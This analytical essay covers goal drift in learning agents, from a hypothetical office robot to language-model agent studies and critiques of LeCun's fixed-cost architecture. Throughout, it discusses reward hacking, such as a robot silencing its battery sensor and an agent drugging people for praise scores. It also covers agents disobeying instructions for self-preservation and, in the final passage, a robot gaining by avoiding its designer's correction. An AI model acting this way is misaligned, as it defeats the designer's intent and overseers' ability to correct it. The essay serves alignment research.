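Derived goals can drift from what the designer intended in at least four ways, and not all of them involve extra rewards. The table shows how each would look to someone who watched only the office robot's battery penalty.

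| What goes wrong | Battery penalty | Would a reward-only agent with accurate estimates do the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The penalty leaves out part of the intention | Low | Yes |
| A derived goal outlives its use | Low | No |
| Derived goals crowd out the primitive one | High | No |
| The agent silences the signal | Low, but wrong | Yes |

The designer of the office robot wanted it to patrol the building. The battery mattered only because the robot can't patrol with a flat one, but the penalty depends only on charge. If standing still uses no charge, the robot scores better by parking than by patrolling. Parked beside the shelf with a full pack, it receives 0 at every step. Patrolling with a well-stocked shelf, it receives −1 at every other step, for a discounted total of −5.3 at a discount rate of 0.9.

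The robot starts on its programmed route, so its goals depart from the designer's intent only as it learns. A stocked shelf, a blocked doorway and a quiet corner become goals because each helps it keep a full battery. A robot that has derived all three incurs less penalty than an untrained one but is less useful to the designer.

The shaping theorem doesn't help here. It preserves the best policy for the penalty as written, and that policy is to park.

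### Goals that outlive their use

A derived goal can also persist after it is no longer connected to its primitive pain, for example if somebody wires the office robot to the mains. At the 2013 rate of decline, a strong abstract pain takes about 16,000 steps to fade below the threshold. If each step takes a minute, the robot would keep restocking the shelf for about 11 days.

A chain of derived goals can last much longer than a single one. The robot fetches packs from a crate in the basement, and every successful trip relieves the lack of packs, which raises the crate's bias weight even though the packs are now useless. The crate's weight starts to fade only once the robot no longer seeks packs. If a chain has three goals and each takes 16,000 steps to fade, the last one disappears after about 48,000 steps, or 33 days.

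A goal also needs very little credit to persist. With the 2013 constants, one success raises a weight from 0.25 to 0.27, and the weight then takes about 770 steps without use to fall back. A goal that gets credit once every 770 steps, even by coincidence, would therefore never fade.

Reinforcement learners can develop a similar problem, known as goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game where the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the end anyway.

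Another of their agents was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce compared with chests. When tested where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting more than it could use. The reward was correct throughout training, and nobody had built in a separate motivation for keys. These agents had stopped learning by the time of the test, so they could not correct the mistake. A motivated learner that keeps learning should eventually lose its motivation to collect extra keys, though this could take a long time because the motivation declines slowly.

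### Old goals in people

People also hold on to goals that have stopped being useful. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people choose goals partly by habit and then plan how to achieve them. This spares them from planning for every possible goal, which would take far too much computation, but habits adapt slowly when circumstances change.

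They tested the idea with a task that required a sequence of decisions. In Gershman's summary, people tended to pursue previously rewarding goals efficiently, even when this made their overall policy worse. A model that learns the value of each goal from experience fits these choices, although Gershman thinks choosing goals by expected prediction error might also explain them.

Suppose the office robot chose goals this way. It has learned a value of 0.8 for stocking the shelf, and its best alternative is worth 0.5. The packs have just become useless, and each pointless trip lowers the value of stocking by 10%. The robot makes five more trips before it switches, even if it plans each one perfectly. The 2013 version of motivated learning lowers a resource's bias weight by only 0.01% when using the resource has no effect.

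Goals derived from a penalty may be especially persistent. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* describes a task in which 192 people were supposed to seek a reward on some trials and avoid a punishment on others. They had to learn from experience how likely each action was to lead to the reward or punishment feature. People often kept avoiding the features they associated with punishment on reward trials, even though those trials carried no risk of punishment. They were less flexible about avoiding punishment than about seeking reward. This fits the persistent avoidance seen in some animals, although here the old goal applied again on later trials, so people had some reason to remember it.

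The idea that a means can become an end is much older. Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. He called this functional autonomy. For example, a sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea years later as a wealthy banker. A miser may learn thrift in hard times and become even more miserly once they are over.

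These everyday examples are suggestive, but they have other possible explanations. The banker may have enjoyed the sea all along, for reasons unrelated to wages. Showing that a motive has become independent would require ruling out any current benefit, which is difficult in a person's life.

Allport also cites experiments with rats, in which the original reason for a behavior is easier to remove. In one, a researcher put collodion, a sticky coating, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the first application, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. In other experiments, rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it later when they were full. Rats that had learned a long path also kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. The cleaning experiment is the closest to the case of a primitive penalty whose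 cause has gone, although it may show only a persistent habit and not a goal.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if skills could become motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. People walk and dress extremely well, but rarely do either for its own sake. Allport replied that only unfinished skills and interests motivate people. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, whereas an adult walks to get somewhere. In his view, art, science and love can motivate people for a lifetime because nobody completes them.

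If Allport is right, a goal with a clear end point should be less likely to take over than one without. For example, a robot whose goal is to have six packs on the shelf can finish, until someone takes one, but a robot whose goal is to have as many packs as possible never can. However, Allport's theory goes further than motivated learning, in which an unused abstract pain gradually weakens, whereas the thrift of Allport's miser grows stronger over the years.

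### When derived goals crowd out the battery

A derived goal may be useful but take time that the agent needs more urgently to reduce the primitive pain. Under winner-take-all selection, whether this happens depends on the relative sizes of the two pains, which are not guaranteed to be on the same scale.

The office robot's battery penalty can't go above 2, but an abstract pain has no upper limit under the 2012 formula. If the bias weight for crates has reached 0.5, the pain of lacking them passes 2 when the robot finds a crate less than once in 16 tries. The robot would then wait at the loading bay for a delivery while its pack ran down, even with a fresh pack on the shelf, because even the penalty for a flat pack would be smaller than the pain of lacking crates.

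Changing the units can also change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the designer halves the battery penalty, so that a flat battery counts as 1. A reward-only agent with no other reward would act as before, because its options would keep the same order. But the motivated learner would now prioritise the lack of crates whenever it found a crate in fewer than one in four tries.

Allport's human examples of crowding out include a businessman who has long been financially secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. Starzyk and colleagues worried about a machine that keeps making money it doesn't need, but the businessman also damages what the money was for.

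Another example is Louis Pasteur, who, according to Allport, was oblivious to health, food, sleep and family for long periods while absorbed in research. Most people are glad he did that work. An agent can neglect its primitive needs and still serve somebody else's purpose very well, so a high battery penalty alone doesn't prove that the robot is failing its designer.

### Silencing the signal

The fourth danger is that the agent lowers the reading without removing the problem. It may be able to do this by acting on the sensor or the circuit that computes the penalty.

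Suppose the robot bumps into a door frame while its battery is low and knocks a sensor cable loose, so that the charge reading jumps to full. The penalty falls from 2 to 0, as it would after a battery pack swap. The network therefore strengthens the link from low charge to bumping, which is also much quicker than fetching a pack.

Further trials would normally correct such a mistake, but with the cable loose, the penalty stays at zero however low the charge gets. Like Ashby's girl who couldn't feel the hot stove, the robot detects no problem, and it stops in a corridor.

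The robot can correct itself more easily if it silences only an abstract pain. Suppose it fills the shelf with used packs that its camera can't tell from fresh ones. The pain of a bare shelf disappears, but the next swap doesn't restore the charge, so the primitive penalty stays high and the robot at least gets evidence that something is wrong.

The rats that stimulated their own reward centres until they died are an extreme case of an animal bypassing its needs, but an agent that has found a shortcut doesn't always become passive. Gershman describes research on addiction in which people planned skilfully to get drugs. Daily heroin users in one study used about $36 worth a day and paid for it through organised economic activity, often in the heroin trade. People seeking prescription drugs sometimes move from doctor to doctor or tamper with medical records.

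Gershman concludes that addiction may take over the choice of goals while leaving the ability to pursue them intact. A shortcut can therefore produce its own chain of derived goals, just as hunger leads to the goals of getting food, money and a job. A robot that had learned to value a loose cable might also learn to avoid the technician who tightens it.

### Goal drift in language model agents

The most detailed recent tests of goal drift use language model agents, which can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. These agents receive their goal in writing. They are not built on primitive pains, and they don't form new pains during these tests. The results can show whether a temporary goal displaces the one it was meant to serve, but not whether a goal derived from a penalty would do the same.

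Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the most relevant experiment, the agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers instructed it to maximise profits first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back to minimising emissions once the fund reached a certain size. They wanted to detect early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal such as making money as a permanent objective.

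By the time of the switch, more than 95% of each portfolio was in high-profit, high-emission stocks. The agent then had ten steps to return to its main goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift through action, such as buying more of the wrong stocks, and drift through inaction, or failing to sell the ones it already held. Both scores compare the agent with one that had pursued the main goal from the start. For example, if the wrong stocks made up 45% of the agent's final portfolio and 5% of the comparison portfolio, the inaction score would be 0.4.

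All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and more so after longer periods of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept to its main goal after 64 steps, with minimal drift through inaction under the hardest conditions. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost none of the wrong stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell those it already had.

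The models may have drifted without coming to value profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of equal length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

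If the explanation is right, the agents were more like Solomon's dogs, which kept jumping after the shocks had stopped, than like Allport's miser. However, when asked to state their goal after a test that combined the switch with pressure to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini named a goal close to profit in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that copies its earlier behaviour might also copy its earlier account of its goal, so these answers don't settle which comparison fits better.

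In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps when only news reports and stakeholder messages pushed them towards another goal. But many drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

In the version with a temporary goal, the agents had to reduce emissions first and then return to maximising profit. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most of the newer models recognised the correct goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old environmental stocks. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them within ten steps when the temporary phase had lasted 32 steps.

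Some of this may have been a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini performed much better when the instructions specified that the available budget included stocks it already held. Unclear instructions are also a problem for the designer, but misunderstanding a goal is a different fault from replacing it.

Another experiment resembles wiring the office robot to the mains. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering.

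The effect of taking over from a drifting agent also varied greatly with the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents' instructions were to put insured patients first, while deaths and staff messages pushed them to treat the sickest first. Because goal drift measures only the distance from what the designer intended, and not whether the intention was good, an agent that gave in would count as having drifted even though many people would prefer it to one that didn't.

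### Means that nobody asked for

A language model agent can also adopt an intermediate goal that nobody gave it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents working in a command line would disobey instructions in order to serve a further goal, such as preserving themselves. They used realistic, low-stakes tasks so that the agents would be less likely to notice a test or play a role. After adjustment, they counted such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1%.

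The test set-up had eight versions, which varied conditions such as monitoring, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route was open. Comparing them can help explain why an agent breaks a rule. An agent that breaks a rule only when it has no permitted way to finish its task is probably using the forbidden step as a subgoal. If it broke the rule just as often when the step had no use, that would be better evidence that the step was a goal in its own right.

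*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for similar behaviour in OLMo-3, an open family of language models, at different points in training. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program can check whether an answer deserves the reward. This reward signal is fixed, like a battery penalty, but it normally scores finished answers and not an ongoing need.

In one test scenario, the model helps organise a climate conference and has access to the planning system and the attendee list. It learns that influential climate sceptics plan to come and might disrupt the event, and it must say how it would handle this. Another language model then scores the answer from 0 to 1 for unintended intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. A high score could mean that the model would take an unwelcome step to make the conference a success. That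 intention would count as a derived goal in the sense used here only if it outlasted the conference, which a single answer can't show.

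## Can a fixed cost or a stated purpose keep derived goals in line?

The office robot's goals drifted even though its battery penalty never changed. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) still centers its design on a fixed signal. Its agent acts to reduce its own discomfort and can't change how it measures that discomfort. Baldassarre and colleagues rely more on people, who tell the robot what they want and can add to those wishes later.

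### LeCun's fixed cost

The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun calls the measure of an agent's discomfort the intrinsic cost. For a robot, it could include primitive penalties for physical overload, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. It could also include drives such as curiosity and a liking for human company.

The other main parts of the agent learn. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, and an actor uses it to plan:

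1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the resulting states.
3. The cost module adds up the cost of those states.
4. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it has a good plan.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two and then plans again.

A trainable critic estimates costs that lie further ahead. The agent stores each state with its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to predict a later cost from an earlier state by reducing

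(later cost − predicted cost)².

Suppose the office robot remembers ten nights that began with a full pack and a bare shelf. On eight of them, the battery penalty forty steps later was 2. On the other two it was 0 because somebody had restocked the shelf. The best prediction for a bare shelf is the average, 1.6. If somebody wires the robot to the mains, the penalty is 0 on each of the next ten nights. The average falls to 0.8 over all twenty nights, and to 0 once the first ten drop out of memory.

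Like any value function, the critic gives the robot a reason to restock only while a bare shelf predicts a penalty.

A third part, the configurator, directs the agent towards subgoals by changing the weights in the total cost:

total cost = *u*₁ × low charge + *u*₂ × collision force + … + *v*₁ × first learned cost + …

The *u* terms belong to the intrinsic cost and the *v* terms to the critic. The configurator could make the robot restock the shelf by raising the weight of a learned cost that measures how empty the shelf is. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals.

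LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" and "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". A robot that could train its own cost could collapse, because the quickest way to reduce its battery penalty would be to learn a formula that always gives zero. It would then have no reason to do anything about its battery.

But the weights in a fixed formula can still change. Suppose the robot can push past a person to reach the shelf, which has a collision cost of 1, or wait, which has a battery cost of 0.8. If both weights are 1, it waits. If the configurator halves the weight on collisions, the weighted cost of pushing falls to 0.5 and the robot pushes.

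LeCun warns that complex changes to these weights could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He therefore suggests keeping the intrinsic weights simple and allowing more flexibility in the critic. That protects the guardrails, but the configurator could still keep a high weight on a full shelf after the packs had become useless.

### What researchers have built

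LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which is pursuing this approach with $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Researchers have made more progress on the world model and the planner than on the intrinsic cost.

LeCun favours joint-embedding world models, which predict an abstract representation of the future instead of every pixel. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, write that in every such model deployed so far, people have added the planning cost by hand after training. This cost is a distance between the predicted outcome and a goal, which is usually given as an image.

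*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-authored, stacks several world models. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and can drop details it can't predict that far. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the level below. In a simulated maze, three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. With four levels, the rate was 63%.

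Hierarchical planning has also helped physical robots. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes an earlier system, HWM, that raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%.

These results partly answer LeCun's open question about subgoals. A planner can take subgoals from its own long-range predictions, as in H-JEPA, or learn them from a few demonstrations, as in *FF-JEPA* (2026). H-JEPA's subgoals are also unlikely to persist after they stop being useful, because in closed-loop control the robot replans after every few actions.

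However, somebody has to give these robots each final goal. They don't work out from a battery penalty that they should care about packs, so their success doesn't show that a fixed cost would keep an autonomous agent in line.

Hu and colleagues replace the handwritten distance with a cost taken from the world model. Their planner estimates how likely the goal is to follow from each sequence of actions, using the same kind of error that the model learned to reduce in training. Given a goal image, it completed 85 of 100 trials on a real robot arm, versus 60 with the handwritten distance.

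This cost comes from a trained network, unlike the immutable cost that LeCun proposed. It also measures only whether a plan is likely to reach the goal, not whether anyone would like the side effects.

### What should the fixed cost contain?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to kind and controllable machines, but argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to achieve this.

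Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun suggests as parts of the cost. An agent that dislikes a low battery may realise that people might not recharge it, which gives it a reason to sweet-talk them or find a way to recharge without permission. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to control people who might hurt it, and a curious agent has a reason to control people who might leave it with nothing interesting to do.

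Byrnes thinks leaving out these three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to work at all, and many useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to seek power and stay switched on.

Treating the agent well also wouldn't be enough. Humans who feel hunger and curiosity can be excellent colleagues, but most of them have social drives too. Byrnes points out that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and that being kind to them doesn't make them kind in return.

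LeCun does propose social drives, such as enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes guesses at how a designer might build them. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby happy?
- Does the robot have human company?
- Is somebody praising it?
- Is somebody in pain?

A network would learn to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain weighted negatively. The designer would then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

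An agent could get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised the agent. Byrnes sees no strong reason to think an agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't say it necessarily would.

The underlying problem is that two networks have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to recognise human welfare, and the critic has to predict the frozen network's future scores. The planner searches for plans that they rate highly, whether or not those ratings are correct.

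Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans. The network scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these gets 9 out of 10. It gives the remaining plan a 10, although that plan should get a 2. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it chooses the bad one even though the network scored 99.9% of the plans correctly.

### A fixed cost in a changing world model

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes the agent's internal representation of the world as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the frozen network's errors less serious, but that people would then have to label representations they might not understand. The representation would also keep changing as the agent learned, while the cost that depended on it had to stay fixed.

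For example, suppose the 17th number in a robot's learned representation is high when a person is nearby, and the designer fixes a cost that penalises collisions when that number is high. After another month of learning, the 17th number might instead indicate whether the lights are on. The unchanged formula would then protect people only when the lights were on.

A battery penalty avoids this problem if it comes straight from a voltmeter. No equivalent meter exists for human distress, so a fixed penalty works best for the simple bodily needs that worry Byrnes and worst for the social drives that are supposed to balance them.

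The designer could freeze the part of the agent that turns images into representations. Hu and colleagues do this in their experiments with a simulated robot arm, and so does *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026). Freezing it gives the cost a stable input, but the frozen part can't learn to represent anything new.

Zhang and colleagues train all the levels of their hierarchy together, and in one of their simulations an irrelevant moving object became harder to locate at higher levels because the model couldn't predict its position far ahead. People in an office also move unpredictably, so a cost based only on the top level might miss them. A designer could probably avoid this by basing the collision penalty on the lowest level, where more detail remains.

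### Could a modified version work?

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) responds to Byrnes by adding an "altruism controller", which would record how much social and self-interested costs usually contribute to the agent's plans in each situation and at each level of planning. For example, the main concern might normally be saving power when a robot plans how to move its arm, and making people happy when it plans its day.

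Suppose social costs usually account for 70% of the difference between the robot's chosen plan for a day and the alternatives. If they account for only 10% one morning, the controller would make the robot reconsider at a higher level or change how it generates plans.

The controller might catch an office robot that spent its whole day collecting batteries, but it would probably miss the heroin plan, because the faulty network would rate that plan as extremely social. The controller can only detect an unusual balance between the costs, not an error in the costs themselves.

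The reply also proposes critics that would check whether a plan meets human standards in subjects such as ethics, psychology and the theory of knowledge. According to the same reply, though, people disagree about these subjects, and a network might not be able to learn them. Two further caveats in the reply are that the altruism controller could fail and that a robot able to tamper with itself could change even the "immutable" cost. One commenter still couldn't imagine what code to write, even if only one person's opinion of good reasoning mattered.

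A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that the world model could learn slowly enough for the other modules, and people, to keep up. Its higher levels might then change little over any five-year period. This would give a fixed cost a more stable input, but would seriously handicap a robot that had to adapt to a new building.

In an April 2025 post, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes makes a similar criticism of a programme based on reinforcement learning from experience. An agent trained this way also needs a reward, so somebody still has to decide what that reward should measure.

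More recently, LeCun has said that it "might be dangerous" for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences (Brown University, 2026). In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls recent incidents with AI agents preventable and blames them on poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes.

Prediction makes some accidents easier to avoid, because a robot that foresees a collision can take another route. But the robot will do so only if its cost includes a penalty for the collision, so Byrnes's question about what the cost should contain remains open however well the robot predicts.

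### Purposes, desires and goals

Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose as something that a designer or user wants from a robot, such as fruit sorted into different containers. They call the robot's internal version of a purpose a desire. A desire is a need if a designer hardwires it, such as keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot learns it, as it might learn to sort fruit for a user.

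In one kitchen, sorting fruit could mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case. In another, it could mean putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

The first difficulty is aligning the robot's mission with the user's purpose. Suppose the user shows the robot apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot could conclude that the user wants each kind of fruit in its own container, or that round fruit belongs in deep containers. Both conclusions fit this example, but in another kitchen the second would lead the robot to put apples and oranges in the same pot. Baldassarre and colleagues count a desire as aligned if it corresponds to the same states of the world as the user's purpose in every setting.

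How well the robot has to perform also depends on what the user wants. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time at putting apples in the pot and pears on the plate, but only 15% of the time with the containers reversed. If any sorted arrangement will do, it can always use the first arrangement and succeed 95% of the time. If the user wants to choose the arrangement later, its average of 55% across the two is a better measure.

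Next, the robot has to connect its mission to the objects around it. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that it could use computer vision to find, for example, two apples, two pears and two containers, and then imagine an arrangement that satisfies the mission. If the user states the purpose in words, the robot can adopt the same sentence as its mission, but the user and the robot may still interpret the words differently, such as whether "fruit" includes tomatoes.

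Hu and colleagues' robot arm does something similar, although they don't use the purpose framework. From a typed instruction and its current view, the system generates several internal representations of what success might look like, then plans towards them. It completed 94 of 100 trials, which is good evidence that a robot can turn an instruction into goals for the scene in front of it, at least for the tasks they tested.

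The robot also has to choose between desires. It can follow a strict order, satisfying its most important desires to a set level before the others have any influence. It can also choose at random, with higher-priority desires more likely to be chosen. Under the usual formula, called softmax, the probability of choosing a desire is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its priority. If avoiding injury has a priority of 2 and sorting fruit has a priority of 1, the robot chooses sorting fruit about 27% of the time.

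A strict order is therefore the safer choice for avoiding injury, and Baldassarre and colleagues give safety as an example of where to use one. But the required level of safety matters, because if the robot had to be completely certain nobody would get hurt, it might never start sorting.

### Correcting a purpose

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot that can visit a person or a charger. The robot has a hardwired need to see a smiling human. The user gives it a mission to visit the person during the day, with each visit worth 1.

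The robot also visits at night, when the person is asleep. It gains nothing from these visits, but the mission includes no penalty for them either. The user therefore adds a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting then. If the robot visits the sleeping person and then fully recharges, its mission score for the night is −9.

If the only route to the charger passes the sleeper, the size of the penalty determines whether the robot goes. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot would still have a net gain of 0.5 from going, but a penalty of 10 would keep it away even when its battery was low.

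The example also shows why stating a purpose isn't a complete safeguard. The user discovered the gap only by watching the robot. The need to see smiles also has the same weakness as Byrnes's frozen network, since a robot with a poor camera might satisfy that need with a photograph.

The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment. The paper deliberately keeps the robot's behaviour the same before and after the correction to show how the scores change, and it leaves methods for solving the main problems to future work. H-GRAIL covers some of what such a robot would need, but it doesn't take its goals from a user's purpose.

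The framework also gives the least guidance on the goals most likely to drift, which are the ones a robot creates for itself. It allows a robot to create missions because they help with other needs or missions, much as Starzyk's agent creates abstract pains. A mission learned from a user takes its value from the user's purpose. The robot would need some other way to decide how much value to give a mission of its own, such as keeping the shelf stocked, and when to drop it.

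### Matching safeguards to failures

Designers can also use smaller safeguards, alone or with these proposals. The table compares them with a fixed cost on the four kinds of failure described earlier.

| Safeguard | Penalty leaves something out | Goal outlives its use | Goal crowds out the battery | Agent silences the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cost | No | No | No | Protects the formula, not the sensor |
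| Needs that can be satisfied | No | Limits the waste | Yes, with a low enough cap | No |
| Fading of unused goals | No | Yes, but slowly | Only if the goal goes unused | No |
| Checks against the primitive signal | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Human correction | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes, if somebody notices | Yes, if somebody notices |

A goal that can be satisfied, such as having six packs on the shelf, lets the robot stop. A cap on the strength of each abstract pain would also help. With a cap of 0.9, the office robot will always swap packs at half charge, when its battery penalty is 1, instead of waiting for a delivery of crates.

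An agent may not learn the limit, however, as the game-playing agent that kept collecting spare keys shows.

An agent that plans ahead can also put unlimited effort into a limited need. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of incurring a penalty of 2 tonight, and each precaution halves that chance. The first precaution reduces the expected penalty by 0.1, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.025. If precautions have no cost, the robot always has a reason to take another. If each costs 0.03 in energy or wear, it stops after two. Limits on needs therefore work better when effort has a cost, and LeCun's suggested penalty for excessive power consumption could supply that cost.

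With the 2013 constants and one step per minute, a strong abstract pain fades below the threshold in about 11 days. If it declined ten times as fast, this would take about 27 hours. The robot would then give up useless packs much sooner, but it would also lose interest in the shelf over a quiet weekend.

The robot could check its restocking goal against the primitive signal by skipping restocking on one night in ten, chosen at random, and comparing its battery penalty with that of other nights. Once it was wired to the mains, it would find no difference and could drop the goal. Before that, at a discount rate of 0.9, a night with a bare shelf would bring about 13.7 more penalty than a night with a stocked one, so the checks would add about 1.4 per night on average.

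This method is weak for goals that matter only in emergencies. If the robot needs its reserve on one night in a hundred, a skipped night will coincide with an emergency only about once in a thousand nights. Until then, the reserve will look useless. A critic that predicts emergencies would do better if its world model is accurate. Neither method can detect a silenced sensor, because that would require a second, independent measurement of the charge.

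Human correction is the only safeguard in the table that can supply an intention the designer forgot. But LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must be closed to external modification would prevent people from correcting it in a running agent. In the altruism controller proposal, immutability is a matter of degree, so engineers could still revise the cost between versions, but the robot in the doorway would stay there until the next version.

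If people can correct the penalty at any time, an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to stop them. Suppose the office robot is parked by the shelf with a penalty of 0 per step, and expects its designer to change the penalty so that it has to patrol. Under its present penalty, patrolling scores 5.3 lower than staying parked, so the robot could gain up to 5.3 by avoiding the designer. Starzyk's 2012 agent wouldn't have this incentive because it doesn't plan around future changes to its pains.
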